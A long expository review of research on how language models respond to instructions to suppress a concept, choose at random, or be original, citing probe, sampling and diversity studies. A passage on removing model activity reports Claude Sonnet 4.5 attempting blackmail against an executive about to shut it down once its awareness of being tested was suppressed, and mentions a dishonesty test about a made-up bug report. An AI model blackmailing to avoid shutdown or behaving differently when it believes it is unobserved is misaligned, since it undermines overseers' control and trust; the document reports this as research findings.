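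A concept can be missing from the lens's list but still present in the model. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors made by Lindsey's method into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, but it affected what the model said far more than that share suggests. In one experiment, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the readable part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The lens therefore seems to pick up the part of a concept that the model can report, which is a reasonable definition of a thought.

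### The Golden Gate Bridge and "damn"

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a finished Claude model and its base model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the lens still showed "bridge" for the finished model, along with "damn", and "Golden" for the base model.

The researchers repeated this with 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names and 10 common nouns. When the instruction was not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared near the top of the finished model's list in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. The figures for the base model were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the finished model registers its own failure to suppress the thought.

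They also point out that they haven't shown the failure itself to be the cause. The ban alone could have the same effect, since people often write about trying and failing not to think of something, and a model could associate the instruction with "damn" whether or not it was failing. Comparing failed attempts with successful ones would test this, but this experiment has hardly any successful ones, because the concept reached the top five at some token in nearly every trial. The same happened when the model was told to think about the concept, so this measure can't show how much the ban weakened it.

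### How much control is this?

Lindsey describes the aquarium experiment as a test of "intentional control", and notes that a model always controls its activity in a trivial sense, because its own parameters determine it. Any change to the prompt also changes the activity, so reacting differently to a recipe and a tax form doesn't show intentional control. Intentional control requires the activity to follow what the instruction asks for. The contrast between "think about aquariums" and "I often think about aquariums" is some evidence that it does.

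A more serious doubt is whether the model is only preparing to write about the concept. Lindsey discusses an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that raises this doubt. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activity and put examples in the prompt, each labeled with how far the model's activity on that example lay along the direction. From these examples, models learned to report where their activity lay along the direction and to shift it on request.

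Lindsey objects that the examples also show the model what kind of text goes with each label. If the model prepares to write such text, its activity will shift as a side effect. The shift could then occur even when the researchers replace the model's words with others, because the preparation comes before the words. Lindsey concedes that the aquarium experiment has a similar weakness. Telling the model to write only the sentence makes the model less likely to be preparing to mention aquariums, but does not rule this out.

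The sum in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment is harder to dismiss as an echo of the prompt, but the model may still have been computing the answer as if it were about to give it. The effect would be real even so. People often hold a phone number in mind by silently rehearsing it, and we still say they are keeping it in mind on purpose.

Control usually also involves noticing a deviation and correcting it, as a driver does when the car drifts towards the kerb. The experiments provide little evidence that the models do this. Even on the generous reading of "damn", the model detects that it is representing the bridge and goes on representing it. So these models can bring up a concept on request and weaken it somewhat, but there is no good evidence that they can keep it out at will.

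### Told not to mention a white bear

Most users who want a concept left out ask the model not to mention it, and don't care whether the model thinks about it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens to the concept inside the model after such a request. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and concepts from 17 categories, including weapons, self-harm and passwords as well as white bears.

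Each prompt began with a request such as "Describe an arctic environment" and came in five versions. One was the request alone, and the other four added "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear", "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or "Do not mention flowers". The researchers excluded replies in which the model broke the ban, so that they could study the concept when the model had left it out of the text.

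For each concept, they trained a probe on examples with and without it. The probe gives a score between 0 and 1,

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's activity, w and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ squeezes the result into that range. A high score means that the probe can recover the concept from the activity. The following table gives the average scores at the layer where the ban and the plain request differed most.

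| Activity measured at | Layer | Not mentioned | Told to include it | Told not to mention it | Ban on a description of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tokens that name the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| all tokens, averaged | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| the last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In most layers and measurements, the concept was easiest to recover when the model had to include it, somewhat harder when the model had to leave it out, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidding a concept keeps it out of the text without removing it from the model.

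### How much of this comes from the prompt

The first two rows of the table include activity at the words "white bear" in the prompt, where a probe for white bears will naturally detect them. At the tokens that name the concept, the average score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any of the model's layers had processed the text, compared with 0.22 when the concept was absent. At that stage the representation of "bear" can't depend on the words "do not" in front of it, and the score was exactly the same when the prompt asked the model to include the bear. So more than two-thirds of the largest difference in the table was there before the model could have begun to apply the ban.

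When the prompt banned a description and never said "white bear", the concept was still much easier to recover than when the prompt said nothing about it. The result held in two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, and rules out the idea that the probe responds only to the name. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still describes a polar bear, and a good probe should respond to that description with or without a ban. In Mistral-7B, the effect of the indirect ban was largest at layer 0, where the words are still represented separately.

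Measuring only the last token largely avoids the problem, because the model has read the whole instruction by then. At that token, the effect of the ban was much smaller. It peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas when the model had to include the concept, the concept stayed easy to recover in the middle and later layers. This is what one would expect if the model represents the concept while reading the ban and then largely stops representing it.

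The last token is also the only place where the ban scores clearly higher than the request to include the concept, at 0.67 to 0.37. The difference probably comes from word order. In the example prompts, the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so the ban's last token is closer to the mention of the bear. The request even scores slightly lower than when nothing mentions the bear, which suggests that at this early layer, information about the bear hadn't yet reached the end of the prompt.

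### Does the concept leak into the answer?

Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. It may never write "knife" but still bring up chopping and cutting boards. To test for this, they measured how similar in meaning the replies were to the forbidden concept. The average similarity was 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.284 when the prompt banned it, and 0.395 when the model had to include it. The difference between the first two is small but statistically reliable, and they interpret it as leakage.

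The replies to the ban on flowers make this hard to accept. Their average similarity to the original concept, such as white bears, was 0.299, which is higher than under the ban on that concept itself. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected replies, since about 12% of replies under the unrelated ban used the concept's name and none under the direct ban did. But an unrelated ban shouldn't bring replies closer to white bears than no ban at all. If adding any ban has this effect, the slight increase under the direct ban needn't come from a suppressed thought of bears.

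Related words can also be part of a good answer. When the model had to avoid mentioning self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. Someone who wants help with a difficult subject but doesn't want to see the term would probably welcome this. Whether it counts as leakage or a sensible paraphrase depends on what the user wanted to exclude.

### Persistence without strong rebound

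Ironic rebound in the strong sense would mean that forbidding a concept makes it more active than merely mentioning it. Ramnauth and Scassellati state this condition as f(suppressed) > f(mentioned) and say that their results don't consistently support it. Mention is the right baseline because the instructions to both groups of students in Wegner's experiment mentioned the white bear.

"Include white bear in the description" is an imperfect baseline because it asks for the concept as well as naming it. A ban could therefore leave the concept less active than this request does but still more active than a neutral mention would. The bare mentions that Gurnee and colleagues tried are a better baseline, and those results also suggest that there is no strong rebound. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a few attention heads attended more to the concept's name under the ban than under the request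 to include it, though average attention was slightly lower. However, they selected these heads because they showed the largest differences, and word order may have contributed here too.

All these measurements took place while the ban was in force, but the rebound in people is best established after they stop suppressing the thought. A closer test would have the model copy one sentence under the ban and another after the user lifts it. It would then compare the second copy with one from a run that mentioned the concept but never forbade it. Wegner's theory also predicts more failures of suppression under mental load. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could represent two concepts at once but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while representing something else, so such arithmetic might serve as the demanding second task.

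The concept may also persist because the model needs to keep track of it in order to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest this, though their probes can't show whether it is true. In one example task, Gurnee and colleagues report that the model needed a representation of the concept in earlier layers to avoid mentioning it, but not to name it. If this holds more widely, "don't mention white bears" and "don't think about white bears" conflict when the model is writing freely, because it would have to represent white bears to obey the first. Someone who only cares about the text would then do better to give only the first instruction.

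### Changing the thought without asking

Besides not naming a concept, someone who wants it out of the model's activity can change the subject. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. After a single colour, colour words dominated the lens and the animals had largely disappeared. In longer lists, words remained active well after the model had read them as long as the category stayed the same, but a new category cleared them within a few words. The result recalls the red Volkswagen that helped Wegner's students, but the model hadn't been told to avoid the animals, so it isn't clear that a new subject would clear a forbidden concept as quickly.

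Developers can also change which concepts come up by training a model on what it would say if interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 unfinished tasks, each followed by a request to reflect and an answer based on ethical principles. They trained it only on the answers. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" came up more often in the lens, even though nobody asked the model to reflect. On a test of whether the model would admit that an earlier bug report was made up, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the activity associated with these words, the score rose back to 0.22. The training thus made the model think about honesty, in the sense that the lens can measure, without instructing it to.

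Removing activity in this way is also the most direct way to get rid of a thought. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, and it often stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the activity associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs with such statements fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the other runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

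## Told to choose at random

A user who asks a language model for a random number from 1 to 100 and gets 42 can't tell from that one answer whether the model chose at random, because a fair draw produces 42 as often as any other number. To detect a bias, the user would have to ask many times and count the answers. Hardly anyone does, so a bias can go unnoticed for a long time. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, imagine a model that recommends the same restaurant to everyone in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each diner gets a sensible suggestion, but the other restaurants lose customers.

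The instruction to choose at random doesn't defeat itself the way "be spontaneous" does. People can obey it by flipping a coin, though they do badly without one. For a language model, the program that picks each token works something like a coin, so the model only has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probability to obey "flip a fair coin".

### Separate calls and sequences

A user can collect 200 coin flips by sending the same prompt in 200 fresh conversations. The model can't balance the totals, because no conversation has access to the others, so the share of heads reflects the probability the model gives to "heads". If the user instead asks for 20 flips in one reply, each flip becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can balance heads and tails as it goes. Equal totals don't make a sequence random, though, since strict alternation between heads and tails also produces them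 and is completely predictable.

Raising the temperature reduces a model's bias towards one option but never removes it. If the scores of two options differ by g, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(g / T). With a gap of 2 in favour of heads, the model gives heads 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures also make unrelated tokens more likely. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, stopped at 1.5 because above that the models produced garbled text with no identifiable coin flip.

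### Two hundred calls

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for random choices in five formats, making 200 separate calls for each at a temperature of 1. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls and gave only 15 of the 100 possible numbers. For a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. It answered G in 47% of calls for a letter and heads in 85% of calls for a coin flip. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

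If a model returns heads in 85% of calls, 200 flips will give about 170 heads. A fair coin gives 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1. The model's count is (170 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 9.9 standard deviations too high, which chance can't plausibly explain, even though any single flip would look normal.

When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42", GPT-4o never picked 42, but it picked 37 in 52% of calls. When they banned 7 from the range 1 to 10, it picked 3 in 71% of calls. The model obeyed the ban, but its choices were still far from random. Word bans often fail when the banned word is the only good answer, but here the model had plenty of alternatives.

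The researchers also asked five other models for a number from 1 to 100, again with 200 calls each.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to a fair draw, but it still picked 73 about 22 times in 200 draws, when the expected count is 2. On average, 200 fair draws would include about 87 different numbers. The large gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both capable models, suggests that general ability doesn't alone determine how randomly a model chooses.

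### How people do

People are also bad at making up random choices, as psychologists have documented for about a century. Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared the models of 2024 with earlier results on people who had to invent coin flips. About 80% of people start with heads, and most of the models did so even more often. Models may have picked up the preference from human writing. Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 single flips at temperatures up to 1. GPT-4 gave heads 89% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 80% at 1.5.

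When people make up a sequence of coin flips, they switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time instead of 50%, and they avoid long runs. The models did this too, often more strongly. Eight fair flips contain 3.5 switches on average, but most models averaged around 5, even at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often simply alternated.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also trained a statistical model to predict each flip from the seven before it. The mean squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin, and earlier research on human sequences had reduced it to slightly above 0.24. Most of the language models were much easier to predict than people, although GPT-3.5 at high temperatures was about as unpredictable.

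The resemblance to people has limits. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces between them, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, so it now switched too rarely. Llama 3 also began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. Llama 3.1, which splits text into tokens in the same way, didn't do this, so the difference probably comes from training.

Human performance also complicates how to judge a model. If a user wants the model to imitate people making up coin flips, it should start with heads 80% of the time, and a perfectly fair model would do worse.

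### Choosing with stated probabilities

Users can also ask for unequal chances. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When the probabilities were swapped, it answered B in all 200. The model therefore used the probabilities to pick the single best answer. When told to choose 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, it chose 1 every time.

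Without any stated probabilities, the model gave A a score 6.5 higher than B's. When it was told to choose B 30% of the time, the gap grew to 14.75, which made B even less likely. To turn this gap into a 70/30 split, the gap divided by the temperature, g / T, would have to equal ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. That requires a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Lovering and colleagues had found a similar pattern two years earlier by reading the model's probabilities directly instead of calling it repeatedly. In one prompt, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability was just over 50%.

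Someone who has to guess the colour does best by always saying "red", because it is right slightly more often than "blue". That strategy is wrong only when the person asking wants random draws from the bag. A model that has learned to give the single best answer will naturally say "red" every time. But this can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o-mini often picked whichever colour the prompt mentioned first, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the one mentioned second, whatever the numbers were.

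### Describing without sampling

GPT-4o can state the probabilities that it fails to follow. Jang and colleagues measured how far its answers were from the target with the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tried eight ways of asking for one choice per call, on five targets. Some prompts told the model about its measured bias, gave it 20 examples, or told it to reason step by step. The average distances were between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to write down the probabilities and had a program do the drawing, the average distance was 0.03.

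A model can reliably describe a distribution by putting nearly all its probability on one correct text, such as "A 70%, B 30%". To choose at random with those odds, it must instead split its probability for the next token, with 70% on A and 30% on B. Being able to write the percentages doesn't ensure that the model assigns those probabilities.

The description was easy in this test because the prompt contained the target, which the model could copy. A test with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys is more informative. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, in separate calls, and in another call it estimated how the public had answered. On average, the estimates were 0.22 away from the real results, while the simulated answers were 0.46 away. In a smaller test, 57% of the simulated people gave the same answer every time when asked the same question 50 times. Real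 people mostly repeat their answers too, but each simulated person was defined only by six facts, such as age, income and party, which would fit many people who disagree with one another.

Jang and colleagues also asked the model for 20 choices in one list, and the proportions were nearly perfect. But the order was almost the same in every list, and the coin flips mostly alternated. The model was apparently composing a list with the right proportions instead of making 20 draws. When the list had only one item, the original failure returned.

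### What training does to the probabilities

Instruction tuning makes the problem much worse. On the five targets, the average distance rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.34 in the tuned version, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none, which might have given the base models an advantage.

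To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and applied different amounts of the parameter change from tuning. Qwen's distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on the two targets with five unequal options.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer one explanation. Developers often tune models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose this preference has weight α, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model. The ideal result of the training is then

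P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ · exp(r(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

and r(y) is the real quality of answer y. Among equally good answers, only the power γ matters, and it is greater than 1, so the most typical answer gains at the expense of the others. From 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the researchers estimated α at 0.57. With an invented β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. Two equally good answers that the base model gives 60% and 40% would then get about 94% and 6%.

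Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so some of the measured preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing. Biased ratings also can't be the whole cause, because Mistral-7B shows the same decline and, according to its public description, was tuned on example responses without training on human preferences.

### Algorithms that start from a favourite number

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and then choose the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 target, that means A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. In all 200 calls, the model wrote a u between 0.23 and 0.65, applied the rule correctly, and answered A.

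Such a procedure converts one kind of random choice into another without creating randomness, so it passes on the bias in u. With five equally likely options, the model also often failed to apply the rule, and its answer matched its own u in only 37.5% of calls.

### Leaving the draw to a program

The simplest solution is to have the model state the probabilities and a program make the draw, which is the method that produced the distance of 0.03. A distance of about that size would be expected by chance from 200 fair draws. A model that can run code can call a random-number generator itself. Either way, the model supplies only the probabilities, which is all that most users need from it.

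A program can also put the randomness into the prompt. In the survey test, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal details between calls. This reduced the distance to the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had almost no effect. The variety comes from the program's choice of prompt, and nobody can set the resulting probabilities in advance because they depend on how the model responds to each version.

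### Writing a random string first

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a way for a model to make the choice within a single reply. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and calculate its answer from the string. Models often add up the numerical codes of the characters and take the remainder after division. If a model writes "q7Z", the codes are 113, 55 and 90, which add up to 258. For a fair coin, the model divides by 2, and the remainder of 0 could mean heads. For a 30/70 choice, it divides by 10, and the remainder of 8 is one of the seven digits assigned to the 70% option.

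The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because adding many characters dilutes the bias in each. If the characters are independent and the i-th has an odd code with probability p_i, then

P(even sum) = ½ · [1 + Π_i (1 − 2p_i)]

If each character has a 70% chance of having an odd code, each factor is −0.4, and after ten characters the product is about 0.0001. The chance of an even sum is then 50.005%. Misaki and Akiba generalize this proof to any number of options. They also show that other calculations work when each character depends on the ones before it, as long as each character stays uncertain enough. The procedure that failed in GPT-4o used a single number, so there were no other numbers to reduce its bias.

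The researchers tested five models on choices with two, three and nine options. They ran each test ten times, with 100 calls per run, and measured the distance from the target distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For a choice between heads at 30% and tails at 70%, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.070 to 0.0015, as good as an ordinary random-number generator (0.0019). GPT-4o improved from 0.117, the value for choosing tails every time, to 0.010. For a fair coin, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string, but it had been nearly fair without it.

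In another test, a model played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in their opponent's moves. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. The model's average score was close to zero with the string method, and worse when it was told only to choose randomly.

The randomness still comes from the program that picks the tokens. If that program always picked the most likely token, separate calls with the same prompt would in principle produce the same string and the same answer. With this method, the program makes many uncertain choices before the answer, whereas a direct request leaves it one choice that the model has already nearly determined. The method comes closer than a random-number generator to having the model itself choose at random, because the model does all the arithmetic without an outside tool.

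The method also depends on the model's skill. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong. A model that uses only the first character of its string also keeps that character's bias. DeepSeek-R1 also chose well when they gave it a new, externally generated random string in each call, but when the options had unequal probabilities, it did slightly better with a string it wrote itself. They suggest that the model writes strings that are easier for it to work with.

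### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Often there is no list of options to draw from, so Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, a method they call Verbalized Sampling. A typical request is for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They argue that tuning pushes the model towards the most typical reply to any prompt, and that the most typical reply to a request like this is a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

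When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states in this way, each state's average probability over ten trials was close to its name's frequency in a large collection of web text. Direct requests kept producing California and Texas. A model that follows the frequencies in its training text still isn't choosing states fairly at random, because a fair draw would give Wyoming the same 2% chance as California.

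Verbalized Sampling also leaves the final choice open. Someone who always takes the first answer from the list may get the one the model gives most often. A program has to draw from the list to make the choice random, as Zhang and colleagues did when they simulated conversations. On the survey questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between this method and simply asking for the probabilities, with distances of 0.23 and 0.22.

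Asking for probabilities may not help much when the aim is only to collect many different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling covered more of the correct answers than a plain request for a list. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a request for all the answers in one list. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 84% of the correct answers with probabilities and 90% without, while Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities.

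### Training on distributions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) change the model's probabilities directly. They collect more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as survey responses, poems in a given form, and draws from numerical distributions. Each training example is a task description followed by many answers in random order. They train a base model to predict only the answers.

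This works because of how the training penalises errors. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are A, and the model gives A the probability q. Its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.7. If the training instead gave one point for each A and nothing for B, the average reward would be q, and the model would do best by always answering A.

The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using tasks that weren't in the training data. One task was random draws from an urn. For Gemma-3-12B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct probabilities was 0.071 in the base model, 0.185 in the ordinary instruction-tuned model and 0.021 after Spectrum Tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.124, 0.086 and 0.032. Qwen3-14B improved only slightly on its base version. Across the three models and seven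 tasks, Spectrum Tuning was better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and worse in one.

Of these methods, only Spectrum Tuning makes a direct request work as the user intended. The trained model gives each option roughly the right probability, so ordinary token sampling is enough. This shows that suitable training can at least greatly reduce the failure to choose at random, and that the failure isn't inherent in language models.

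Models trained with Spectrum Tuning follow other instructions less well than models given ordinary instruction tuning. On IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether responses meet explicit requirements, Gemma scored 0.41 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.81 after ordinary instruction tuning. The gap was smaller for Qwen, which scored 0.71 and 0.87. The Spectrum-tuned models often ignored requests such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues trained them from base models and didn't aim for chat ability, so combining the two kinds of training might work better. They also suggest that the two goals may conflict fundamentally, in which case developers would need separate models for giving the best answer and a random one.

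## Told to be spontaneous or original

People who call a reply spontaneous can mean that it is hard to predict, that it breaks an established pattern, or that it wasn't prompted by a request. A reply often has only some of these properties. If a chatbot answers forty questions in the same dry format and then writes a limerick when the user says "surprise me", it breaks the pattern. But a request prompted the limerick, and if the chatbot writes one whenever a user says "surprise me", the limerick is also predictable.

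Researchers can measure how predictable a model's replies are by collecting many answers to the same prompt, and they can count how often the model departs from a pattern. A user can ask for unpredictable replies or for departures from a pattern, and a model that obeys has done what the user wanted. But no model, however capable, can produce an unrequested reply by obeying a request for one.

### Breaking a pattern in the conversation

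Language models tend to continue the pattern of earlier replies in a conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how well an instruction holds up against this tendency. Each conversation began with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". It continued with 1 to 50 exchanges in which the researchers had written the model's replies, all of them "EU". They then asked one more question and recorded whether the model's own answer followed the instruction or the pattern.

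They tested 13 models on 13 instructions, and three of the models on three more. Five instructions were to give a fixed word or sentence whatever the question was. Eight were to give full answers of a certain kind, such as a translation of the question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, or JavaScript code when they were in Python. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

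| Model | Fixed word or sentence | Full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Half of the lengths tested were eight exchanges or fewer, so these averages give short conversations a lot of weight. With fixed answers, four of the 13 models followed the instruction no more than half the time after a single contrary exchange. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 such exchanges.

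The test differs from an ordinary request for spontaneity. Its instruction specified exactly what to do instead of the pattern, while "surprise me" leaves the model to choose an alternative. The instruction also came before the pattern, whereas a user bored with formulaic answers complains after reading them, and a recent complaint may have more effect. Still, the results suggest that starting a new conversation is worth trying for a user who wants a change of style, because it has no earlier replies for the model to copy.

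### Which instructions hold

Models followed instructions for full answers 43% of the time on average, compared with 27% for instructions for fixed answers, although the two Llama models did better with fixed answers. Full answers require the model to deal with the question, and they also vary from turn to turn. To find out which difference matters, Camassa and Shiller gave three models the additional instructions. When told to classify each question as science or humanities in one word, the models followed the instruction about as rarely as instructions for fixed answers. When told to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or a geographical topic, they followed the instruction about as often as instructions for full answers. Variety therefore seems to help models keep following an instruction, probably because a series of different sentences gives them no single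 string to copy.

The content of the instruction matters too. Models complied 32% of the time when told to answer "I love being helpful" and 18% when told to answer "I hate being helpful". For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33% and 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this, since it followed the true or agreeable instructions 87% of the time and the false or disagreeable ones 6%. But each agreeable instruction competed with a disagreeable pattern, so a model may have been favoring the agreeable sentence or avoiding the disagreeable one. When the models had to express a liking or dislike of helpfulness within full answers, the average gap was only 4 percentage points, and Kimi K2 had a 51-point gap in the opposite direction.

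Letting a model reason first helped in the two models tested. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% with fixed answers, and GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% in this comparison. But reasoning can also lead a model to abandon the instruction. In one trace, Hermes-4 identified the instruction to translate into Russian, but concluded that the user must have meant French because all the earlier replies were in French. This inference has some basis, since a user who continues for 43 turns without objecting may well be satisfied. In another trace, which is harder to defend, Hermes-4 worked out that every answer should be "USA", said it would correct the earlier mistakes, and then answered "EU".

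### Why general ability predicts so little

Qwen3 235B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, yet it almost never kept to a fixed answer, while Llama almost always did. Camassa and Shiller compared the models' results with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and IFBench, a test of following instructions. Neither score correlated significantly with success on fixed answers. For full answers, the correlation was 0.35 with GPQA and 0.55 with IFBench, the latter just short of significance. With only 13 models, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship, so the evidence against one is much weaker for full answers than the headline finding suggests.

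One reason to expect a weak relationship is that continuing a pattern is also an ability, which models use to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. Here, that ability makes the instruction harder to follow. The researchers suggest that attention heads specialised in copying dominate when the answer is a short repeated string. Whether a model follows the instruction or continues the pattern may then depend on the details of its training. The researchers compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3.1, an open model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised its success on full answers from 4% to 22%, and further training on tasks with checkable solutions brought no improvement. They have no firm explanation for Llama's results.

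Models also predict their own resistance poorly. When asked just before a fixed answer whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern, they were right 83.5% of the time, compared with about 73% for always predicting the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but did so in 93%.

### How alike open-ended replies are

When a user asks a model for something original, the reply has to differ from the model's usual answer. A user who asks only once can't see the usual answer, because the conversation has no earlier replies to compare. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 requests with many possible good answers and collected 50 replies to each from every model. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. In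 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" as the motto for a self-help page.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of the data and found that replies to the same request that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeding 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling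 method intended to increase variety. The replies therefore still converge, but much less than the original comparison suggests, and a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its baseline only indicates the scale.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the replies seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original replies, and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The two-group description was wrong because the replies were even more alike than it implied. They also tried twelve topics with newer models, and time was one of the least varied. People might choose the river nearly as often, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried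 to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for products aimed at college students with human ideas from a university course. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the human ones to be in the top 10%, judged by whether potential customers would buy the product. Raters found GPT-4's ideas only slightly less novel, but as a set they were considerably more alike. AI ideas were also less diverse in data from three earlier studies, by amounts ranging from small to very large.

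### Asking for originality and supplying variety

Adding "creative" to a request changes the replies, but it isn't clear that it produces more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five wordings with 15 models. They asked for a creative metaphor, for one that avoids clichés, for inspiration from an unexpected field, for the work of a poet known for startling imagery, and for something other than what most language models would write. They measured variety with the effective number,

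N_eff = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

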